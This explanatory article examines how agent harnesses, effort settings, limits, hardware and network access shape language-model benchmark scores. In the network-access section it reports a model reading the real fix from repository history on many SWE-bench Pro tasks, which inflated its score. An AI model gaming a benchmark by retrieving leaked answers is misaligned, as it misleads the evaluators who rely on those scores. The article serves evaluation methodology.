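# Comparing frontier language models as agents in the same harness, and what the rankings show about capability

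## What an agent benchmark score measures

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems that take actions rather than only answer questions. The systems fix bugs in real software, operate a computer by typing commands, search the web or deal with a simulated customer, and a program usually grades the result. A leaderboard ranks the scores, usually with the name of a language model next to each, such as a version of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. People use these rankings to choose models. The scores also matter for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such benchmark as part of the company's effort to track how far its models can act on their own.

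An agent benchmark tests an agent system, which consists of a language model and a harness, so the model's name identifies only part of what produced the score. A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that shows the model its task, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, reports back what happened and decides when to stop. The harness can greatly affect the score. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

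### What the harness does

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, a model and a harness, and divides the harness's work into six jobs. The harness turns raw signals such as terminal output or screenshots into something the model can read. It selects the context that the model receives on each call. It runs the loop of calls, including retries and the stopping rule. It also converts the model's output into actions, stores files and history, and checks or blocks actions that break its rules. An action that the model proposes takes effect only when the harness executes it.

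Harnesses vary widely in how much of this they do. mini-swe-agent is at the small end, with a core of about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the bash command line, and appends every step to a plain history. Products such as Claude Code and Codex, the native harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, are at the other end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex supplies a command-line tool, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user adds. Codex also ships with separate instructions for particular models, so swapping the model can change part of the prompt too, which means that M and H are not fully separate.

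An evaluation harness is separate from the harness that runs the model. It sits outside the agent, hands out the tasks, starts the agent systems, and collects and grades the results. An experiment in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used both kinds, with Terminus 2 running the model and Harbor grading the work. Usage varies, however. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls its evaluation software the "HAL harness" and the software around the model a "scaffold".

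### One task from start to finish

One task that OpenAI's reviewers cited as a good example comes from a bug report on GitHub. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It crashed because the program tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The agent system receives the text of the report and a copy of SymPy's code from just before the fix.

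The harness first builds the context, then sends it to the model. Bolin explains that in Codex, the context consists of general instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, rules about which files the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the user's request, which here would be the bug report.

The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command. Suppose the reply is a tool call to search SymPy's files for `kernS`. The harness runs the search command inside a container, a sealed-off environment with the required software already installed. It then adds the request and the output to the end of the context and calls the model again. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the model keeps no memory between calls. It therefore can't see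 anything from earlier calls that the harness leaves out of the context.

The loop repeats until the model submits or reaches a limit. In January 2025, Anthropic described a typical run on another bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its current model at the time. The model looked through the repository (the project's folder of code), wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it and got the reported error. It then edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 steps, and some never finished because the context filled up.

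Small decisions in the harness matter. Models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving out of the starting folder, so Anthropic's engineers made the tools accept only full paths. Their editing tool replaced text only if it occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error so the model could retry. The same model would presumably have failed some of the tasks it solved if the tools had been cruder.

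A run normally ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. The harness can also end the run at a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and long runs can reach it. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. Anthropic's simple harness instead ended the run at 200,000 tokens.

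The evaluation software then grades the attempt by running tests that the agent never saw, regardless of whether the model thinks it succeeded. For the SymPy task, one test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns `2*x/(x-1)`. That test fails on the old code and must pass after the fix. Other tests that passed before the fix must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The attempt fails if any of these tests fails. Anthropic found some failures a little unfair, because the model had solved the problem but not in the form that the tests assumed.

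A run is one attempt by one agent system at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial".

### The main benchmarks

Most agent benchmarks keep this structure and change the tasks and the grading. Six of them recur in comparisons of models:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks like the SymPy one, all from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers picked them from the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, filtered out of about 90,000 proposed code changes.
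- SWE-bench Pro has longer jobs. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 problems from 41 repositories that may take a professional hours or days, and they keep part of the set private.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a job such as building the Linux kernel from source. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
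- GAIA consists of complex questions that call for web search as well as reasoning.
- τ-bench puts the agent in customer service, for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer.
- CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of computational research papers. Kapoor and colleagues use its hardest version, along with GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench.

SWE-bench has the longest record of these benchmarks and is now dated. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. Frontier models have since passed 80% on the Verified set, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports faults in most of the 138 problems the company audited.

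### From runs to a score

The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved with one attempt at each. An agent system that solves 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 70%. Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. This notation is useful mainly because it makes it obvious when a score is reported without its harness.

A model's output varies from run to run, so a task that an agent system solves today it may fail tomorrow. Let pᵢ(M, H) be the chance that model M in harness H solves task i in a single run. For a benchmark of n tasks, the true pass rate is the average of these chances:

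B(M, H) = [p₁(M, H) + p₂(M, H) + … + pₙ(M, H)] / n

The figure on a leaderboard is usually an estimate of that average. Some evaluators instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k do. For an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

An average score also doesn't show which tasks a model solved. In one of the first SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues told each model which files needed editing. Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. That means both models solved the same 38 or so tasks, while Claude 2 alone solved about 72 and SWE-Llama alone solved about 53. A ranking by total score puts Claude 2 first without showing that SWE-Llama did better on those 53 tasks.

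B(M, H) treats everything else as fixed, including the token budget, the time limit and the tasks. Published scores often differ in these as well. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group could validate on its own machines.

### Three claims in one ranking

Say a leaderboard puts model M₁ a few points above model M₂. A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

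1. This agent system beats that one. In symbols, B(M₁, H₁) > B(M₂, H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the harnesses in the test.
2. This model beats that one under most harnesses: B(M₁, H) > B(M₂, H) for most H that people might sensibly use.
3. This model will do better at real work, on tasks that are in no benchmark.

Each item on this list after the first requires evidence that the one above it does not, and it is easy to move from the first to the last without that evidence.

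The claim that one agent system outperforms another needs the least evidence. It holds if the tasks and grading are sound and the gap is too large to be luck. The open leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified supports this kind of claim. Its entries range from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, according to the SWE-bench website. This is enough for someone who wants to use the winning system unchanged on similar tasks. But it may not show which model is better, because two models and two harnesses have four possible scores, and such a leaderboard may contain only B(M₁, H₁) and B(M₂, H₂). If H₁ is the better harness, it may account for the first system's entire lead.

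For this reason researchers often run every model in a common harness. The SWE-bench team does so on a leaderboard called Bash Only, with the same 500 tasks and mini-swe-agent around every model. This is a real improvement. It still does not establish that one model beats another under most harnesses, and a little algebra shows why. Any score splits into four parts:

B(M, H) = overall average + effect of M + effect of H + interaction of M with H

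The interaction is how much a particular harness raises or lowers a model's score beyond the harness's average effect on models. Subtracting M₂'s score from M₁'s under the same H cancels the overall average and the effect of H, leaving the difference between the two model effects plus the difference between the two interactions. If the interactions were all zero, every harness would give the same gap, and one common harness would be enough to rank the models. If they are not, M₁ may lead only because this harness suits it better.

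Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the barest harness and lost to it by 2 points in the most elaborate one. With 100 tasks and two runs of each, gaps that small could well be luck, so this is weak evidence that changing the harness really reverses the order of the two models. It is better evidence that a two-point lead in one harness is little reason to rank one model above another.

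A comparison therefore needs several harnesses and some view about which ones count. It is hard to say what "most" harnesses means because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, the field has no standard way to measure how different two harnesses are or to draw a fair sample of them. A sample full of variations on Claude Code, for example, might well favor Claude.

The claim about real work goes beyond B, because even if M₁ beat M₂ in every harness, that would only show that M₁ is better at B's tasks. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that fewer than a tenth of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, similarly argues that the tasks in command-line tests are often unlike developers' ordinary work.

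A benchmark can also miss an improvement that matters in practice. Anthropic, an interested party, reports that the code-review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex tasks.

Evidence about real work has to come from outside the benchmark, either from results on actual jobs or from a record of the benchmark's rankings matching the rankings on such jobs. A company can skip the leaderboard and test both models on its own work, in its own harness. It would then know which model to use there, even if that model loses in most other harnesses.

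## Choosing the harness for a comparison

An evaluator comparing models as agents can run them all in one common harness, run each in its native harness, or run every model in several harnesses. This choice can determine which model ranks first.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, ran six models in three harnesses: one of their own, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (a developers' kit related to Claude Code) and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The models worked through ten long scenarios from a benchmark whose jobs include building a board game in stages. The score is the average share of a grading checklist that the work satisfied, rather than a pass rate. Two of the six models did as follows:

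| Model | Li and colleagues' harness | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |

In the harness from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 leads by 6.6 points. When each model runs in its own developer's kit, Opus 4.5 leads by 12.6. Averaged over all three harnesses, the two models are practically tied, at 56.5 and 56.4. With only ten scenarios and no error bars, none of these margins is firm. But the three designs would give different results even with perfect data, because they measure different things.

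### What each choice can show

A common harness gives every model the same prompts, tools and rules, so no model gets better software than another. It is also the cheapest design, with one piece of software to maintain and one set of runs per model. Such comparisons used to be surprisingly rare. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier results on the nine benchmarks in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of HAL's models in the same harness.

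A common harness may suit one model better than another. It may also be software that no customer uses, and its faults affect every result. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running models in a harness from τ-bench's official repository before they noticed that its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. They had to drop all the results from that harness.

A native harness is closer to what customers buy, and its developer has a strong incentive to make the model do well in it. It is useful for comparing products but a poor way to compare models, because the harness changes along with the model. Some models have no native harness, and existing ones change frequently. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses.

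Running every model in several harnesses is the only design that can separate a model's general lead from its fit with one harness, but it is expensive. Seven models in three harnesses make 21 combinations before any repeat runs, and evaluators tend to save money by using fewer tasks or repeats, which makes the results depend more on luck. Kapoor and colleagues had to rely on single runs for most of HAL because of cost.

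Staff at Epoch AI, giving their own view rather than the organization's, say in a newsletter post that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models. They say evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to measure the frontier, meaning the most that current AI can do. They warn against customizing the harness for each model, because the evaluator may end up tuning the software until the score rises.

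This is mostly good advice. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will underestimate it with a weak common harness, and a researcher comparing two models doesn't want to compare two companies' products by accident. But the claim that one standard harness is "usually enough" is doubtful. The same post reports that switching harnesses moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%. If harnesses can move scores that much, and move some models' scores more than others, one standard harness is enough only when the gap between the models is large.

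### How a harness changes a model's success

Harnesses differ in their tools. In mini-SWE-agent, which has only bash, the model edits files by writing shell commands. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Depending on the harness, an edit tool may require the exact text to replace, a patch in a fixed layout, or the whole new file. A model that keeps getting the format wrong wastes steps on failed edits.

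A strong model can often work around a missing tool. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The harness can still change how a model works. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested models on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench, the paper-reproduction benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent, a harness made for this benchmark, but in only 3% of runs in Claude Code. Across models, such answers were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and used the figure instead.

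When a long run fills the context window, Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the old history, as Codex does. This compaction lets the run continue but may lose a detail that the model needs later. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so the run ends when the history no longer fits. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, Liu and Han lost 11 of 45 runs on the hard tasks this way, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. Yet mini-SWE-agent's total was about the same as theirs, because most of those 11 runs were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses. Runs that fill the context are often already going badly. Compaction presumably matters more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite a study in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score in a window of 20,000 tokens.

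Retries can matter more. Every model response has a maximum length, and Qwen3.8-27B often reached it. On the other 447 tasks in Liu and Han's set, Claude Code hit its limit in 52 runs and prompted the model to continue each time. OpenCode did not do this, and 34 of its runs ended at a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on these tasks, and 34 runs are nearly 8% of the total, so the missing retry could account for much of the gap. In a follow-up test on 73 affected tasks, a higher limit raised OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs. This is consistent with that explanation, but chance could also explain the gain (p = 0.076).

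Some harnesses also tell the model to check its work before submitting, for example by writing a test. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to label 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, then compared runs with and without such checks, controlling for the benchmark, the model and the task. The odds of success were 1.87 times as high with a check (95% interval 1.39 to 2.53), and 1.58 times as high when the agent recovered from one of its own errors. But an agent that is far from a solution may never have anything to check, so a harness that forces every model to check its work might improve results much less than these figures suggest.

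Stopping rules affect how unfinished work is scored. On one CORE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code fixed a bug in the paper's code and computed the right answer, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the software collected it, so the run counted as a failure. A slower harness will lose more runs this way, even with an equally capable model.

### Why familiar tools may help

Developers often train models on agent tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. If the developer uses its own harness, the model gets a lot of practice with that harness's tool names, argument formats and error messages. In a different harness, it may call tools incorrectly, misread an error or neglect a useful tool, and each mistake uses up steps and context.

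Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on recorded runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when tested in another. The base models' scores varied far less between harnesses.

For commercial models, the evidence that training explains these differences is mostly circumstantial. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5 points higher in the Claude Agent SDK than in Li and colleagues' own harness. They suggest that training explains the gain, but they did not test this. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which Anthropic did not make, also improved in the Claude kit, by 10.6 and 8.6 points. Li and colleagues speculate that the developers of these two models trained them for the kit, but the kit may also just be good, although GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking both did worse in it than in Li and colleagues' harness.

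Models don't always score best in their native harness. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent but only 36 in Claude Code, its native harness. The two runs used different reasoning settings, and a three-task gap is small, but if familiarity with the harness were the main factor, the model would probably have done better in Claude Code.

### What tests with the same model have found

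HAL's evaluation software accepts any harness that provides one standard Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, so Kapoor and colleagues could change the model and the harness separately. They made 21,730 runs with nine models. On three benchmarks, they compared a specialist harness with a generalist one. The generalist harness had the same setup for every benchmark, with web search, a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor.

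One of the three was SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The specialist harness there was SWE-Agent, which has special commands for editing code, and it won 11 of 12 comparisons with the generalist harness. OpenAI models scored 34 to 48 points higher in SWE-Agent. For example, GPT-5 solved 46% of tasks in SWE-Agent and 12% in the generalist harness, and o3 solved 46% and 0%. Claude models scored 8 to 30 points higher in SWE-Agent, while DeepSeek R1 did slightly better in the generalist harness. Most of these results come from single runs, but a 34-point gap on 50 tasks is too large to be luck.

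Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, reached a very different result. This study compared native harnesses with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from any company, on private tasks from four company codebases and on recent programming-contest problems. Keeping the tasks private made it unlikely that the models had seen the answers in training. Each system attempted the same 80 tasks twice:

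| Model | Native harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither kind of harness showed a clear advantage. Arjmandi points out that this does not show they are equally good, since a difference of several points either way would fit the data. The tasks are also not a random sample. Arjmandi first ran both native systems on 256 tasks, then kept all 24 on which they disagreed and filled the remaining places with equal numbers of tasks that both had solved and tasks that both had failed.

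The near-zero average for Opus 4.8 also combines opposite results on two types of task. The native harness scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 codebase tasks and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If the pattern holds up, the average of −1.25 mostly reflects how many tasks of each type were in the pool.

The stopping rule also affected this comparison. Arjmandi ended each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, 11 of which passed. The native harness reached it once, and that run failed. If Arjmandi had counted every timeout as a failure, as originally planned, the neutral harness would have passed about 43% of its runs and the native harness 49%. The native harness would then have led by about 6 points instead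 of tying, though a lead of that size could still be chance.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran many of the combinations unchanged to see how much scores vary from run to run. No harness led overall. They had enough tasks for 12 fairly precise comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, and in eight of these they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from Claude Code, even though Anthropic makes both. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the lead was not significant.

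*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) tests the model of that name in eight configurations, with the same decoding settings and tasks in each. The company's own DeepSeek Harness appears in three modes. In Minimal the model has only a command line, in Standard it has 26 tools, and in PTC it writes short programs that call the tools. DeepSWE is a set of software-engineering tasks.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
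|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

These scores are averages over eight runs per task on DeepSWE and three on Terminal-Bench, so they are steadier than most similar figures. The two harnesses that offer only a command line came first on both benchmarks. The version of Claude Code made little difference, with four versions scoring between 68.4% and 69.8% on DeepSWE. DeepSeek-AI takes the table as a sign that the model works well in any harness, and credits the variety of tools in its training data. That is fair, since even OpenCode reached almost nine-tenths of the best DeepSWE score. Still, the 8.7-point range is wide compared with the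 gaps that usually separate top models.

Liu and Han tested the same model and got a different result. On DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by 8.7 points. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On their larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Differences in software versions and reasoning settings may explain part of this, but it seems that the best harness for a model can also depend on the tasks.

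A model can also get the same score in two harnesses by solving different tasks. In the CORE-Bench study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The two harnesses also tended to fail in different ways. Across the three models that Nadgir and colleagues tried in several harnesses, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity, while all 20 of OpenCode's came from running out of time, failing to install the software that a paper needed, or giving up.

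Nadgir and colleagues add that choosing the best harness for each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. But taking the best of three attempts raises the score even if all three use the same harness, because a model that fails a task once may solve it the next time. Liu and Han found that rerunning an unchanged system typically changed the result on 13% of hard SWE-bench tasks, and switching the harness changed the same share. The 12 disagreements on CORE-Bench are 31% of the tasks, so the harness probably did matter there, but some of the disagreements must be due to luck.

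### Why the effects range from none to very large

One reason is that some large gaps come from software that doesn't work properly with the model. When Kapoor and colleagues moved o3 from SWE-Agent to the generalist harness, its score of 0% looked more like a fault in the connection between the two than an inability to program. The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can also make a harness look much worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

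In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Both CORE-Agent and HAL's generalist harness use smolagents, an agent library from Hugging Face, so the largest gaps in both studies involve OpenAI models in harnesses built on the same library. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that switching between well-supported harnesses typically produces gaps of 40 points.

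Models also differ in how well they cope with a faulty setup. In one CORE-Bench task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4, running in CORE-Agent, left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, in the same harness and with the same kind of broken link, replaced the links in a few extra steps and solved the task. This fits the view of Epoch AI's staff that harnesses matter most for weaker models, but GPT-5.4 is hardly a weak model, so persistence may matter as much as general ability.

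A harness has less room to affect scores on easy tasks. GPT-5.5 solved every one of Arjmandi's contest problems in both harnesses, so those problems could not have shown a difference between the two. Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses on Liu and Han's easier tasks.

Averaging over models also understates the harness's effect. Liu and Han's three harnesses look interchangeable on average because OpenCode's large loss with one model and large gain with another partly cancel out. They cite a preregistered study on GAIA that also found a significant interaction between model and harness. Headline figures such as "up to 15%" usually overstate the harness's effect because they report the largest of several noisy differences.

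The size of the harness effect varies with the model and the harness. For a strong model, a reasonable guess is that switching between mature harnesses that work properly with it changes the score by a few points either way, and occasionally by 10 or more. If the harness is unfamiliar to the model or badly connected to it, the score may be almost useless as a measure of the model.

### Published scores from unlike setups

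Many published comparisons use none of the three designs. Leaderboards mix harnesses freely, as Liu and Han note, and readers can't always tell from the table in a launch report which harness produced a rival model's score.

DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, compares the model with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several open models in one large table. The table gives one score per model and benchmark but does not list the harness used. DeepSeek ran its own model in the Minimal mode of its own harness on most coding benchmarks and in mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE. It used Claude Code for visual tasks, and also for a security benchmark because of how Claude Code compacts long sessions. It used the official harnesses for two other benchmarks.

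Some of these choices have a sensible reason. DeepSWE's official setup includes mini-SWE-agent, for example, so using it makes the score easier to compare with other official ones. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking is harder to defend. DeepSeek's model came first with 90.6%, ahead of Opus 5 at 89.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%, Kimi K3 at 88.3% and GLM-5.3 at 88.2%. DeepSeek-AI itself measured the same model at 88.0% in Claude Code, which would have put it fifth.

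## Keeping the other settings equal

Even if DeepSeek had run every model in its table in mini-SWE-agent, the scores might not have been comparable. Runs in the same harness can still differ in how much the model reasons, how long it can run, how much memory its container has and whose servers it runs on. Any of these settings can favor one model, and most of them leave some evidence in the logs.

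### Reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting (such as low, high or extra-high) that controls how much they reason before they act. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied effort for eight models while keeping the harness fixed. Higher effort often raised the score, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and only 73 at extra-high. Each task was run only once, so that drop could easily be chance.

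The effect differs between models. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data work for companies, raising the setting from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for GPT-6 and Claude models. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on reverse engineering, Claude Opus's score fell from 0.517 at low to 0.448 at extra-high, while Codex did best at its highest setting.

Giving every model the same effort label doesn't make their effort equal. Kimi K3 has no medium level, so *Argo-Bench* runs it at high when the label is medium. It also runs Gemini 3.8 Flash at high when the label is extra-high. Leaving the setting blank doesn't equalize effort either, because defaults differ between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the documented default was medium for the GPT-5.6 models but high for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

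Some APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) return the effort level with each reply. If an API doesn't, the evaluator can check the setting by counting reasoning tokens. If changing the level has no effect, the setting may never have reached the model. When Epoch AI's staff ran GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, through one provider, it performed the same at all three levels because the service forwarding the requests had not passed on the right setting.

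### Step, token and time limits

A limit that is the same for every model may affect only one of them. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the others. Of the 56 runs that reached the turn limit, 43 came from Muse Spark 1.3.

Models from the same family can also differ in this way. In leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its maximum output length, and the maintainers say a setting that allows longer outputs, which they had left off, might have helped. Some of its failures may therefore come from the setup.

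The log normally records why each run ended, so an evaluator can count the cut-off runs for each model. Actual use is also worth checking against the limit. The agent loop in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, checks the budget only between steps, so a single long call can exceed it.

Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models in two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the gap at the standard limits was therefore due to speed rather than ability.

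More than half of the failed runs at the standard limits were timeouts, and the weakest systems had the most. Smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks with longer limits but still leveled off below the stronger models, so time wasn't their only problem. If run times bunch up at the limit for one model and not another, that is a sign that the limit is affecting the ranking.

### Processor and memory

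Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* provides the best evidence that the computer itself affects results. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic's engineers first ran the benchmark on a cluster that killed any container as soon as it exceeded that amount. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The official leaderboard uses a provider that tolerates brief overshoots.

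The engineers then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones (p < 0.01).

Most of the gain came from letting the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the cap to three times the recommended amount cut container errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising the cap further cut errors by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points.

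A tight memory cap can favor one model over another because models start differently. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the math from scratch and avoid the problem.

The 6-point gap is between extreme settings for one model. The error is probably smaller in a comparison that runs both models on the same cluster, because some of the effect cancels. Some bias could remain, since Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in its other models but varied in size. The test matters most for scores that different companies measured on their own machines.

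Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match. That advice seems sensible for Terminal-Bench but may be too cautious for lighter tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

When the system kills a container for using too much memory, the log typically shows exit code 137. If that code appears mostly in one model's runs, the evaluator should rerun the tasks with a higher memory limit and see whether the score gap changes.

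### Network access

An agent with open network access can sometimes find the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-bench Pro containers include project history that can contain the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked every site except approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower under these restrictions at their top effort setting.

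Open internet access favors models that look for existing answers, and it can make higher effort look more useful than it is. But blocking all access isn't a good solution, because many tasks require the agent to install software.

The live web also changes between runs. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a recheck of the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, which found that a substantial share of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. A model tested later may do worse for that reason alone. Evaluators can check the logs for commands that read later versions of the project, visits to sites that host the solution, refused connections and failed downloads.

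### The interface and the provider

The message format a harness uses can have a large effect on a model's score. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it on every turn, and 64 when the harness dropped that reasoning. The company blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which does not support sending the reasoning back.

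MiniMax sells access to its own API, and its post gives no run counts or error bars. But the explanation makes sense, because a model loses any plan that the harness leaves out of the context. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where M2 scored 69.4 with its reasoning returned and 67.2 without it. Returning the reasoning might also explain part of M2's gain in the Claude Agent SDK in Li and colleagues' tests, since Anthropic's format supports it.

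An evaluator can check in the logs whether the second request contains the reasoning from the first reply. Refusals also need checking. Zhu and colleagues note that a provider's content filter can block a prompt that the same model would accept through another provider, and the blocked run then looks like a failure by the agent.

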